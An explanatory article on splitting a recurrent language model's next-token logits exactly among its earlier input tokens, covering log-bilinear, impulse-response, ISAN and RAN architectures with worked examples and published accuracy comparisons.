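# Splitting a recurrent language model's next-token prediction among its past inputs

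## What does it mean to give each earlier word credit for a prediction?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. After "so long and thanks for", most readers of English expect "all" or perhaps "the", and "wasn't" would surprise them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the rest spread over the other words in the vocabulary. The pieces are called tokens, and a token may be a character, part of a word or a whole word. The examples below use whole words because they are easier to follow.

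Suppose a text contains "loud" and "dog", and a language model gives "bark" a probability of 0.80 as the next word. Giving each earlier word credit means saying how much it contributed to that prediction. For most neural networks, there is no agreed way to do this, because the earlier words interact as the network computes its output. But in some models, including certain recurrent networks, the score of each candidate next word is a sum with one term for each earlier word, so a word's credit is its term in the sum.

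A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries a hidden state along with it, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. Dymetman and Xiao (2016), in *Log-Linear RNNs*, write the general recipe in a few lines. Leaving out any extra conditioning information, the first is

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the newest token, $h_{t-1}$ is the old hidden state and $f$ is some learned function. A second function turns $h_t$ into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden state does not grow with the text, so the first token and the five-hundredth have to share the same few hundred numbers, and none of those numbers carries a label with the token it came from. That is why credit is hard to assign in a recurrent network, and why a network that permits an exact split is worth a close look.

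### Logits, softmax and log-odds

The scores are called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the logits of all the candidates need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If $z_y$ is the logit of candidate $y$, then

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}.$$

The probabilities of two candidates $a$ and $b$ have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other, leaving $p(a)/p(b) = e^{z_a - z_b}$. This ratio is the odds of $a$ over $b$, and its logarithm, the log-odds, is the difference between the two logits. Adding 5 to every logit would leave every probability unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the logits of other candidates.

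The model case for everything that follows is multi-class logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting things into categories. Next-token prediction fits it if every word in the vocabulary counts as a category, a view that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) take in an earlier draft of the same textbook. The input is a list of features $x_1, x_2, \dots$, where a feature might be 1 if "dog" occurs in the text and 0 if it does not. Each feature has one learned weight for each candidate, and each candidate also has an intercept, a learned constant that belongs to no input:

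$$z_y = b_y + \sum_j w_{j,y}\, x_j.$$

Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, points out that when most features are zero, it is easier to think of this sum as looking up the column of weights for each feature that is present and adding the columns together.

### A worked example

In this example, a model has three candidates for the next word, "bark", "meow" and "run", and the text so far contains the words "dog" and "loud". The weights are invented.

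| | bark | meow | run |
|---|---|---|---|
| intercept | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "dog" adds | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| "loud" adds | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **logit** | **3** | **−0.5** | **1.5** |
| exponential of the logit | 20.09 | 0.61 | 4.48 |
| probability | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The middle rows are the contributions. Together with the intercept, they add up exactly to the logits.

Each contribution also multiplies the odds of one candidate word over another. "Dog" adds 2 to "bark" and takes 1 from "meow", a difference of 3, so it multiplies the odds of "bark" over "meow" by $e^3$, or about 20. "Loud" adds a difference of 0.5, which multiplies the odds by another 1.65. The intercepts favor neither word, so the final odds are about 33 to 1.

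Against "run", "bark" starts behind by a factor of 2.7 because of the intercept. "Loud" happens to cancel that lead exactly, so the final advantage of "bark", 4.5 to 1, comes entirely from "dog". The credit "dog" gets for "bark" therefore depends on the rival word. It is 3 in log-odds against "meow" and 1.5 against "run".

### Why the credit does not add up in probabilities

Most people would rather have the answer in probabilities: "dog" accounts for so many percentage points out of 80, "loud" for so many more. The same model gives these probabilities when one or both words are missing:

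| words present | bark | meow | run |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| "loud" only | 0.384 | 0.233 | 0.384 |
| "dog" only | 0.604 | 0.030 | 0.366 |
| both | 0.798 | 0.024 | 0.178 |

A word's effect on a probability can depend on which other words are present. Adding "dog" first raises the probability of "bark" by 39 percentage points, and adding it after "loud" raises it by 41. For "meow", even the sign of the effect changes. "Loud" always adds 0.5 to the logit of "meow", but it raises the probability of "meow" from 0.212 to 0.233 when it is the only word present and lowers it from 0.030 to 0.024 when "dog" is there too.

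The cause is the denominator of the softmax. "Loud" adds 0.5 to the logit of "meow" and 1 to the logit of "bark". Once "dog" has made "bark" the most likely candidate, the increase for "bark" raises the denominator so much that the probability of "meow" falls, even though its logit has risen. The log of a probability equals the logit minus the log of the denominator. The logit is a sum over the earlier words, but the log of the denominator is not. Because the log of the denominator is the same for every candidate, it cancels when we compare the log probabilities of two candidates.

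Statisticians call a model log-linear when its logits are sums of terms contributed by features of the context, and the name comes from this equation. A feature with weight $w$ multiplies a word's score by $e^w$ before the score is divided by the total. The lecture slides of Smith (2017), *Natural Language Processing (CSEP 517)*, list interpretability as a reason to build language models this way, though they apply the factor to the probability itself. In the example, "dog" adds 0.5 to the logit of "run", which multiplies its score by 1.65, but the probability of "run" drops from 0.58 to 0.37 because "dog" adds more to the logit of "bark".

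### The first language models of this kind

Log-linear language models predate neural ones. Smith traces one motive for them, better use of sparse data, to work from 1993. The standard method at the time, the n-gram model, counts how often short sequences of words occur in a large body of text. A log-linear model replaces these counts with features designed by hand. Neubig's list includes the previous word, the word before that, membership in a class of similar words, and endings such as "-ing". For Smith's example opening "The man who knew too", a feature for "previous word is 'too'" could raise the scores of "much", "many", "little" and "few" together without changing the score of "hippopotamus".

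Each term in such a model belongs to a feature, which may depend on one earlier word or several. If every feature depends on only one, grouping the terms by word splits the prediction exactly among the inputs. Neubig's bag-of-words features are the simplest case, because each earlier word in the sentence adds its own column of weights regardless of its position. But designers also want features for combinations, such as "the previous word is 'dog' and the one before it is 'hot'". The term for that feature belongs to the pair, and the model provides no way to divide it between the two words.

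Features that combine inputs are hard to do without. Smith gives the textbook example of a quantity that should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is present and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of the two inputs can't produce this quantity, but a weighted sum that also includes their product can. So the features that make a log-linear model more expressive are often the ones that prevent a clean word-by-word split.

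Mnih and Hinton (2007), in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, kept the plain sum over words and dropped the hand-made features. Their log-bilinear model learns a vector for every word in the vocabulary, and it learns a separate matrix for every position in the context: one for the previous word, another for the word before that, and so on. Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, give the equations in their clearest form. The model multiplies the vector of each context word by the matrix for its position and adds up the results, which yields a predicted vector for the next word. It then scores each candidate by how well the candidate's own vector matches the prediction:

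$$z_w = b_w + \sum_i (C_i\, r_{w_i})^\top q_w.$$

Here $r_{w_i}$ is the vector of the context word in position $i$, $C_i$ is the matrix for that position, $q_w$ is the vector of candidate $w$, and $b_w$ is an intercept that reflects how common the candidate is. Mnih and Hinton used one table of vectors for both context words and candidates, while Mnih and Teh used separate tables. "Bilinear" means the score is linear in the context vectors and also in the candidate's vector.

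Each term of the sum is the contribution of one word in one position. "Dog" three places back adds a fixed amount to the logit of "bark", whatever the other words are. "Dog" five places back adds a different amount because it passes through a different matrix. This is logistic regression again, but with far fewer weights. Mnih and Hinton's vocabulary had 17,964 words, so a separate weight for every pairing of context word and candidate would have required about 323 million weights for each position. With vectors of length 100, their model needed about 1.8 million weights for the shared table of word vectors and 10,000 for each position.

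The log-bilinear model also predicted well for its time. Prediction is usually measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Trained on 14 million words of news text, the log-bilinear model with a ten-word context reached a perplexity of 107.8, compared with 123.2 for the best n-gram model. In an earlier experiment with 10 million words, a shorter context and a different training schedule, the n-gram model did better, with 116.2 against 124.7. By 2012 Mnih and Teh were describing the log-bilinear model as the simplest neural language model and noting that more complex networks could beat it. It is also limited by its fixed context, since a word eleven places back contributes nothing to a model with a ten-word context, whereas a recurrent network has no such cut-off.

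Two later uses of "log-linear" are unrelated to splitting a prediction among past inputs. The "log-linear RNN" of Dymetman and Xiao is an ordinary recurrent network whose output layer scores candidates by features specified in advance. *Log-Linear Attention* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text times its logarithm.

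### Faithful and plausible

An exact split guarantees that the arithmetic is right. Whether it explains anything is a separate matter, and doubts arise even in ordinary logistic regression. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft works through a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, with weights made up for the purpose. The review in question calls a film hokey and its writing second-rate, then admits that the film was enjoyable and the cast great. The classifier gives it a 0.70 probability of being positive. The log-odds behind that figure are 0.833, and they split as follows:

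| feature of the review | contribution |
|---|---|
| three positive words | +7.5 |
| two negative words | −10.0 |
| contains "no" | −1.2 |
| three first- and second-person pronouns | +1.5 |
| contains "!" (it does not) | 0 |
| length, 66 words and punctuation marks | +2.93 |
| intercept | +0.1 |

The review's length tips this classifier toward the positive label. The positive and negative words together contribute −2.5, which counts against the label, and without the length term the probability of a positive review would be 0.11. Crediting the length is therefore faithful, meaning that it correctly reports how the model uses an input. Hardly anyone would find it plausible, though, because a plausible explanation agrees with what a human reader expects, and someone asked to justify the label would probably point to "enjoyable" and "great".

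Even the faithful number, 2.93, depends on a baseline that nobody chose for its meaning. The feature is the logarithm of the length, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so 2.93 measures the review against a one-word review. If the designers had measured length against the average review instead, as people often do when they rescale features, they could have changed the intercept to keep every prediction the same, but the credit for length would have changed.

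Recurrent networks have these difficulties and others, because a word's effect has to pass through every later update of the hidden state before it reaches the output. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) presents a recurrent network designed so that its predictions split exactly, and describes a rival method for another kind of network as "exact, but not unique". Contributions can therefore add up exactly to a prediction and still explain little about why the model made it, so a contribution must meet some further condition to count as a reason.

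## Which recurrent networks allow an exact split, and what does it cost them?

At each step, an ordinary recurrent network multiplies its old hidden state by a matrix and adds a term for the newest token. It then passes each entry of the result through a curved function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. This curve prevents an exact split. Suppose two tokens each add 1 to the same entry before tanh is applied. The entry becomes tanh(2), or 0.96. With only one of the tokens, it would have been tanh(1), or 0.76, so the other added only 0.20. Since both tokens made the same contribution, nothing in the network determines which should be credited with 0.76 and which with 0.20.

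Without the curve, the new hidden state is the old one times a matrix, plus a vector from the newest token. If the logits are also a matrix times the hidden state, plus intercepts, we can follow each token's vector from the step where it was added through to the logits, so the split is exact. Three architectures from 2013 to 2017 set the matrix and the vector in different ways, so a token's contribution depends on different things in each.

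### The impulse-response model

Pachitariu and Sahani (2013), in *Regularization and nonlinearities for neural language models*, took an ordinary recurrent network and simply left out the curve. They named the result the impulse-response language model. In the notation used so far, it is

$$h_t = R\,h_{t-1} + W x_t, \qquad \ell_t = Z\,h_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the newest token, so $W x_t$ just picks out that token's column of $W$. $R$ is the transition matrix, which is the same at every step. $Z$ is the readout, the matrix that turns the hidden state into $\ell_t$, the list of all the candidates' logits. Starting from a hidden state of zeros and reading three tokens gives

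$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= W x_1 \\
h_2 &= R W x_1 + W x_2 \\
h_3 &= R^2 W x_1 + R W x_2 + W x_3.
\end{aligned}
$$

Each new token multiplies everything already in the hidden state by $R$ once more. A token that the network read $\tau$ steps before the newest one has therefore picked up $\tau$ factors of $R$, and its contribution to the logits is

$$Z R^{\tau} W x_{t-\tau}.$$

No other token appears in this expression, so "dog" three places back makes the same contribution to the logits whatever the surrounding text.

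The log-bilinear model of Mnih and Hinton also has this property, and Pachitariu and Sahani point out the similarity between the two models. The impulse-response model uses powers of one matrix instead of the log-bilinear model's separate matrix for each position, so what it learns about a word two places back carries over, slightly changed, to the same word three places back.

Pachitariu and Sahani made $R$ diagonal, so each entry of the hidden state fades at its own rate, set by a number between −1 and 1. An entry with a value of 0.9 retains 35% of a word's effect ten words later, while one with a value of 0.5 retains 0.1%. When they trained the model on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words of text, most entries faded quickly, but a few retained information for up to 50 words. The formula for the contribution holds whether or not $R$ is diagonal.

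### The input-switched affine network

The network that Foerster and colleagues designed, the input-switched affine network or ISAN, is also free of curves, but every token has its own transition matrix:

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}, \qquad \ell_t = W_{ro}\,h_t + b_{ro}.$$

$W_{x_t}$ and $b_{x_t}$ are the transition matrix and the offset of the newest token, $W_{ro}$ is the readout and $b_{ro}$ holds the intercepts. ("Affine" means linear plus a constant.) The network also learns an initial hidden state, $h_0$. Three tokens now give

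$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= W_{x_1} h_0 + b_{x_1} \\
h_2 &= W_{x_2} W_{x_1} h_0 + W_{x_2} b_{x_1} + b_{x_2} \\
h_3 &= W_{x_3} W_{x_2} W_{x_1} h_0 + W_{x_3} W_{x_2} b_{x_1} + W_{x_3} b_{x_2} + b_{x_3}.
\end{aligned}
$$

A token's contribution is its offset, carried through the matrices of all the tokens after it and then through the readout. For the token at step $s$ and a prediction at step $t$, that is

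$$\kappa_s^t = W_{ro}\, W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\, b_{x_s}.$$

The order of the matrices matters, and the newest token's matrix goes next to the readout. The newest token has no later matrices, so its contribution is $W_{ro}\, b_{x_t}$. The paper prints this as $b_{x_t}$ alone, which must be a mistake, because in its main model an offset has 216 entries and a contribution to the logits must have 27. Elsewhere, the paper multiplies the offset by the readout.

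The initial state also contributes a term, $W_{ro} W_{x_t} \cdots W_{x_1} h_0$, which is not assigned to any token, although every token's matrix multiplies $h_0$. The logits are exactly the sum of the intercepts, this term, and one contribution from each token.

The following example of the split uses invented numbers. The text is "buy hot dog", and the hidden state has two entries. To keep the readout simple, the first entry is the logit of "bark" and the second is the logit of "bun". The initial state and the intercepts are zero.

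| token | offset | what its transition matrix does to the old state |
|---|---|---|
| "buy" | (0, 0.5) | (no effect here, since the old state is zero) |
| "hot" | (0, 1) | halves the first entry, keeps the second |
| "dog" | (2, 0.5) | subtracts the second entry from the first, triples the second |

"Buy" writes (0, 0.5). "Hot" leaves that unchanged and adds (0, 1), which makes (0, 1.5). "Dog" turns (0, 1.5) into (−1.5, 4.5) and adds (2, 0.5), so the logits come to 0.5 for "bark" and 5 for "bun". Following each offset separately gives the contributions:

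| | bark | bun |
|---|---|---|
| "buy" | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| "hot" | −1 | 3 |
| "dog" | 2 | 0.5 |
| **logit** | **0.5** | **5** |

By itself, "dog" favors "bark". "Bun" scores higher because the matrix for "dog" changes the contributions of the words before it. If the text had been "buy hot day" and the matrix for "day" halved both entries, "hot" would have added only 0.5 to "bun" and nothing to "bark". Words before "hot" can't change its contribution. The ISAN can therefore express the combination "hot dog" without the pair feature that a log-linear model would need, and the effect appears in the row for "hot".

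### The recurrent additive network

In 2017 the standard recurrent network for language was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It controls its memory with gates, lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2017), in *Recurrent Additive Networks*, removed most of the LSTM's other machinery and kept two of its gates. The update of their recurrent additive network, or RAN, is

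$$h_t = i_t \circ v_t + f_t \circ h_{t-1},$$

where $v_t$ is a learned vector for the newest token and $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new vector the network writes, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old state it keeps. After three tokens,

$$h_3 = i_3 \circ v_3 \;+\; f_3 \circ i_2 \circ v_2 \;+\; f_3 \circ f_2 \circ i_1 \circ v_1,$$

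so the hidden state is a weighted sum of the token vectors. The weight of each vector is its own input gate times every forget gate since.

Lee and colleagues tried two versions of the output, and the logits split exactly in only one of them. That version, which they call the identity output, feeds the hidden state to the readout unchanged, so a token's contribution to the logits is the readout matrix times its weighted vector. The other version applies tanh to the hidden state first, which prevents an exact split because the tanh of a sum is generally not the sum of the tanhs.

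Even there, the split comes with a condition, because the network computes its gates from the old hidden state as well as from the newest token:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_{ih}\,h_{t-1} + W_{ix}\,x_t + b_i),$$

and likewise for $f_t$ with its own weights. The function $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The old hidden state holds traces of all the earlier tokens, so all of them can affect how much of the newest one gets through. The contributions add up to the logits as long as we treat the gates as fixed numbers, the ones that the network happened to compute on this text.

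A small example shows what that condition means. Suppose a RAN has one entry in its hidden state, which serves as the logit of "loan", and its forget gates stay at 1. The vector for "bank" is 4. At the start of a text, the input gate for "bank" is 0.75, so "bank" contributes 3. After "river", the gate is 0.25, so "bank" contributes 1. "River" contributes −1, so the logit after "river bank" is 0. Subtracting the contribution of "river" would give a logit of 1, but removing the word from the text gives 3, because the input gate for "bank" also rises to 0.75.

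In the other two networks, we can erase the vector that one token writes without changing any transition matrix, so the logits change by exactly that token's contribution. In a RAN, erasing the vector also changes the gates of every later token.

| network | what carries the old state forward | what the token writes | what its contribution depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| impulse-response model | one fixed matrix | the token's vector | the token and its distance |
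| ISAN | the newest token's matrix | the token's offset | the token and all later tokens, in order |
| RAN with identity output | a forget gate computed from the newest token and the old state | the token's vector times an input gate | the token, all later tokens and, through the gates, all earlier tokens |

Some gated networks fall between the last two rows. *Rational Recurrences* (Peng, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) discusses several whose gates don't depend on the hidden state. In one of them, the simple recurrent unit, the forget gate depends only on the newest token, so it acts as a diagonal transition matrix for that token, and the hidden state splits as it does in an ISAN. In another, the quasi-recurrent network, the gates depend on a short window of recent tokens, so a few earlier neighbors also affect each contribution. Peng and colleagues prove their results for single-layer networks.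 This restriction matters because in a two-layer network, the second layer's gates take the first layer's output as input, and that output depends on every earlier token.

If the gates ignore the hidden state, a computer can also calculate them all at once for the whole text. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removes the hidden state from the gates of two standard networks for this reason and drops their tanh as well. The linear-recurrence layers in some current language models use similar updates.

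### Computing all the contributions in one pass

The formula for the ISAN suggests taking each token's offset and multiplying it by one later matrix after another. For a text of 500 tokens, that would take about 125,000 multiplications of a vector by a matrix. Starting from the logits and working backward takes only one matrix product per token:

1. Let $G$ be the readout matrix $W_{ro}$, and start at the newest token.
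2. The token's contribution is $G$ times its offset.
3. Replace $G$ by $G$ times the token's transition matrix, move back one token, and return to step 2.

When the tokens run out, $G$ times the initial state gives the one remaining term. In the "buy hot dog" example, $G$ starts as the identity matrix, so "dog" contributes its own offset, (2, 0.5). Multiplying by the matrix for "dog" gives

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

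and this times the offset of "hot", (0, 1), is (−1, 3), as in the table. One more multiplication, by the matrix for "hot", gives the $G$ for "buy".

The same pass works for the other two networks. For the impulse-response model, step 3 multiplies by $R$ every time. For the RAN, it multiplies each column of $G$ by the matching entry of the forget gate. If we only want to know why the model scored one candidate higher than another, $G$ can be a single row, the difference between the two candidates' rows in the readout. Each step back then takes about as much computation as reading a token did.

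At each step, $G$ is the gradient of the logits with respect to the hidden state. It gives the change in each logit for a small change in each entry of the state, and standard software for training neural networks can compute it. In the impulse-response model and the ISAN, multiplying $G$ by the written vector gives the exact contribution. In a RAN, the software must treat the gates as constants; otherwise the gradient will include their effects.

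Each pass splits only one prediction among the past inputs. When the next token arrives, every older contribution is multiplied by one more matrix, so the next prediction requires another pass.

### From characters to words

Foerster and colleagues trained their ISANs on characters because a word vocabulary would require far more parameters. Their main model has 216 entries in its hidden state and 27 tokens, the letters and the space. Its 27 transition matrices, one for each token, account for 1,259,712 of its 1,271,619 parameters. With the same hidden state and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the matrices would contain about 467 million parameters.

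Hardly anyone wants to know what the "o" in "dog" contributed, but contributions to the same logits can be added, so the word's contribution is the sum of the contributions of its letters. There is a second way to arrive at the same number. Reading "d", "o" and "g" in turn has the same effect as reading one big token with the matrix and offset

$$W_{\text{dog}} = W_g W_o W_d, \qquad b_{\text{dog}} = W_g W_o\, b_d + W_g\, b_o + b_g.$$

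Every matrix applied after the word multiplies $b_{\text{dog}}$ as a whole, so carrying this one offset forward gives exactly the sum of the three letters' contributions. The offset is also the same wherever the word occurs. Foerster and colleagues point out that storing the matrices and offsets of common strings would take more memory but let the network read each string with the same amount of computation as a single character.

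Readers can group the letters by syllable, word or clause equally well. In their best-known example, the letters of "annual" form one group whose sum shifts the next-letter prediction toward "revenue". But a sum can hide the effects of individual letters. If one letter of a word adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, the two cancel in the word's total.

### What linearity costs the impulse-response model

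The experiments on accuracy date from 2013 to 2018 and use networks that are small by later standards, but they show which restrictions reduce accuracy on which tasks. For models that predict characters, researchers measure accuracy in bits per character, where lower is better. A model that needs 3 bits is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely characters. The usual test is Text8, the first 100 million characters of a cleaned-up English Wikipedia that contains only letters and spaces. Guessing at random among the 26 letters and the space would take 4.75 bits.

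A linear network without switching predicts characters poorly. Foerster and colleagues trained one, in effect an impulse-response model for characters, and it reached 3.1 bits. Naive Bayes, a classical method that also multiplies together one factor for each earlier character, reached 3.3. Making the linear network bigger did not help, presumably because a letter is little help in predicting what comes next without its neighbors, and this network has to give the letter the same effect whatever they are.

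One remedy is to put a nonlinear function between the hidden state and the logits. This brought the linear network down to 2.15 bits, and Pachitariu and Sahani had reached 2.12 bits with a similar design. But with a nonlinear output the split is no longer exact, and both figures are still well above the 1.55 bits of Pachitariu and Sahani's ordinary recurrent network.

Words are kinder to the linear model, probably because a word means something even without its neighbors. Pachitariu and Sahani compared the impulse-response model with an ordinary recurrent network on three bodies of text. The figures are perplexities, for which lower is again better:

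| | impulse-response model | ordinary recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Text8, read as words | 197 | 179 |
| about 500 novels from Project Gutenberg | 103.5 | 79 |
| Penn Treebank, no regularization | 137 | 126 |
| Penn Treebank, best regularization | 102.5 | 107 |

On the two large collections, the ordinary network's perplexity is lower by 9% and 24%. On the much smaller Penn Treebank, the linear model has the lower perplexity once both models are trained with regularization, techniques that keep a model from memorizing its training text. The proposed explanation is that the curves let a network store more patterns, which helps only when there is enough text to learn them from.

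Training length also affects the comparison. In a first version of the paper, the ordinary network had a perplexity of 191 on Text8 after ten passes through the data, only 6 points better than the linear model. After 50 passes, the ordinary network had reached 179, while the linear model had stopped improving. Stopping early would have made it seem that requiring an exact split barely worsens predictions.

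The linear model did slightly better than the ordinary network on one test, despite having much worse perplexity on the novels that both had trained on. The test has 1,040 sentences, each with one word missing and five words to choose from. The linear model picked the right word 52.6% of the time, against 51.3% for the ordinary network. Pachitariu and Sahani then built a variant in which some entries of the hidden state had to fade slowly, and used only those entries to choose the word. This variant got 60.8% right, a record at the time, while their best ordinary network with a similar arrangement got 55%. They suspect that the linear model does well on this test because it is poor at local patterns and so relies more on distant words, which the test requires.

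### What the ISAN and the RAN give up

Giving each character its own matrix closes most of the gap on Text8. In the comparison by Foerster and colleagues, the networks in each row have the same number of parameters, and the figures are bits per character:

| parameters | ordinary recurrent network | LSTM | ISAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.88 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 320,000 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| 1.28 million | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

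At the largest size, the ISAN performs as well as the other networks with less computation per character, since it uses only one of its 27 matrices at a time. At the smallest size, it performs worse. Its 27 matrices have to share the 80,000 parameters, which limits its hidden state to about 53 entries, whereas an ordinary one-layer network could have about 250.

The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The figures for the other networks come from *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), in which Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo used hundreds or thousands of training runs per architecture and task to find the best training settings. They conclude that well-tuned recurrent networks of all the common kinds can store nearly the same amount, about five bits per parameter, and that this limit determines how well a network does on several tasks. If they are right, we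 should expect roughly a tie between networks of this size with equal parameter counts, and we learn little from it about whether language needs the curves. Larger networks also got well below 1.58 on the same data, and the best one in a comparison that Lee and colleagues compiled reached 1.27.

The difference between the ISAN and the LSTM is clearer on harder tests. When Foerster and colleagues made every pair of characters a token, the ISAN had to divide its parameters among 729 matrices. With 1.3 million parameters, it needed 3.55 bits per pair, while the LSTM needed 3.4. They attribute the gap to the small matrices and suggest that the ISAN might catch up at very large sizes, where adding parameters no longer helps the other networks.

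On the Billion Word Benchmark, a much larger and more varied collection of text, an ISAN with 18 million parameters reached 1.4 bits per character and one with 41 million reached 1.36. The best LSTM, with 44 million, reached 1.1. Its 0.26-bit advantage over the larger ISAN adds up with every character, so over six characters, a short word and its space, the LSTM gives the actual text about three times as much probability. Foerster and colleagues chose the training settings by hand in this experiment because the runs took so long, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

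The RAN loses less. Lee and colleagues put it in place of the LSTM in existing systems and kept most of the settings that other researchers had tuned for the LSTM, which if anything favors the LSTM. The perplexities were:

| | LSTM | RAN, tanh output | RAN, identity output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, medium networks | 82.7 | 81.9 | 85.5 |
| Penn Treebank, large networks | 78.4 | 78.5 | 83.2 |
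| Billion Word Benchmark | 47.5 | 47.9 | 47.2 |

The RANs did this with about two-thirds of the LSTM's recurrent parameters. Only the networks in the last column allow an exact split. The large ones did almost 5 points worse on Penn Treebank, but there was a slight gain on the Billion Word Benchmark, where training stopped after five passes. On Text8, the tanh version reached 1.38 bits per character, and the identity version has no score because its training was unstable.

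The RAN's accuracy also depends partly on its gates' use of the hidden state, which weakens its split. Levy, Lee and colleagues tested a similar network whose gates did not take the hidden state as input (*Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, 2018). In the large Penn Treebank setting, its perplexity was 82.9, against 78.8 for the LSTM. With medium-sized networks, it did no worse than the LSTM.

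### Is the limit one of form or of size?

The linear network on characters is limited by its form, since it stays at 3.1 bits however large it gets. The ISAN is different, as a theorem in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) shows. They describe a language model by a table of its logits. Each row is a possible beginning of a text, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate for the token after it. The entry is that candidate's logit minus the average over all candidates. If the table has rank $d$, then, as *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains, there are $d$ beginnings such that every other row is a weighted sum of their rows.

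Golowich and colleagues prove that a model of texts up to some fixed length can be written as an ISAN with $d$ entries in its hidden state exactly when these tables have rank at most $d$. Their ISAN is slightly more general than the original, because a token's matrix may also depend on its position in the text. For texts of limited length, the tables are finite, so their ranks are too. Every language model, including a nonlinear one, is therefore equivalent on such texts to an ISAN of some size, though that size could be extremely large.

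We don't yet know how large it would have to be in practice. Golowich and colleagues computed parts of the table for a range of modern language models, with up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations. They found that low-rank tables approximate these parts well, and that the approximation improves steadily as the rank increases. But the theorem covers only exact rank, and they leave the approximate case for future work. They also describe the ISAN that Foerster and colleagues trained as "far from state of the art".

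Their version of the ISAN removes the offsets by giving the hidden state an extra entry that always equals 1 and moving each token's offset into that token's matrix. This doesn't change the predictions. But a token's contribution is calculated from its offset, so every token now contributes zero, and the formula attributes the entire prediction to the initial state.

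## When do the contributions match what a reader would expect?

Foerster and colleagues knew that an ISAN could do without offsets, but they kept them because they believed offsets steady the training and make the network much easier to interpret. The architecture doesn't guarantee easier interpretation. The contributions depend on what the network has learned, so the only way to find out whether they look sensible is to compare them with what we know about the text.

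### "Annual revenue" and "higher than"

In the best-known example, the ISAN has to predict the letter after "_annual_reve", where the underscore stands for a space. The main candidates are "n", for "revenue", and "r", for "reverse". The top prediction is "n" when all the contributions are added up, but changes to "r" when those of "_annual" are left out. Most readers would also explain the "n" by pointing to "annual", since "annual revenue" is a stock phrase and "annual reverse" is not. Foerster and colleagues also let the network continue the prompt "annual reve". Both samples they print begin with "revenue", and one goes on to "seven five three million".

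If we drop the contributions of "_annual" from the sum, what remains is exactly what the network would predict if the text began with "_reve". This is because the contributions of "_reve" in an ISAN don't depend on anything that came before, and the hidden state in this example starts at zero. The RAN failed this test in the "river bank" example. But the equality holds only when we remove words from the beginning of a text. Deleting a word from the middle also removes its matrix, which changes the contributions of all the words before it.

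The second example groups the letters by word. When the network predicts the letters of "than", the earlier words "was" and "higher" both make large contributions, as measured by the norm (the square root of the sum of the squares of a word's contributions to all the logits). Foerster and colleagues then shorten the context one word at a time. Without "was", the network assigns "than" a lower probability, and without both words, a much lower one.

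Any reader would expect "higher" to contribute. "Was" is harder to judge, but it may help because "was higher" usually leads to a comparison, whereas "higher" alone could also lead to "education".

The shortened contexts are better evidence than the norms, because a norm measures size without direction. A contribution that lowers the logit of the right letter by 3 has the same norm as one that raises it by 3. The norm also counts changes that don't affect the prediction. If a word raised all 27 logits by 1.92, no probability would change, but its contribution would have a norm of 10, the top of the color scale in this example's plot.

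The network's designers picked both examples to illustrate it. They don't report how often the largest contributions fall on the words a reader would choose, so the examples show that such agreement occurs but not that it is typical.

### The nearest characters as n-gram corrections

A comparison with letter counts is less open to this objection, because it covers all 27 characters. When Foerster and colleagues applied the softmax to the ISAN's intercepts alone, the resulting probabilities matched the frequencies of single characters in the training text. When they added the contribution of one character $x$, $W_{ro}\,b_x$, the probabilities came close to the frequencies with which each character follows $x$. An n-gram model would get both sets of frequencies by counting single characters and pairs.

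So the contribution of the newest character corrects the intercepts. Suppose "e" is 4 times as common as "u" in general, but "u" is 400 times as likely as "e" after "q". The intercepts put "u" behind "e" by 1.4 in log-odds, but the pair frequencies require it to be ahead by 6.0, so the contribution of "q" has to make up the difference of 7.4. We can check that number against a count, but we can't do the same for the contribution of "annual".

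The next contribution is a correction to the correction. It belongs to the second-newest character and equals $W_{ro}\,W_{x_t}\,b_{x_{t-1}}$, so it depends on the last two characters and on nothing else. Together with the candidate, that makes a string of three. Each step further back lengthens the string by one. In terms of probabilities, the corrections multiply:

$$p(y) \;\propto\; e^{b_{ro}(y)} \times e^{\kappa_t^t(y)} \times e^{\kappa_{t-1}^t(y)} \times \cdots$$

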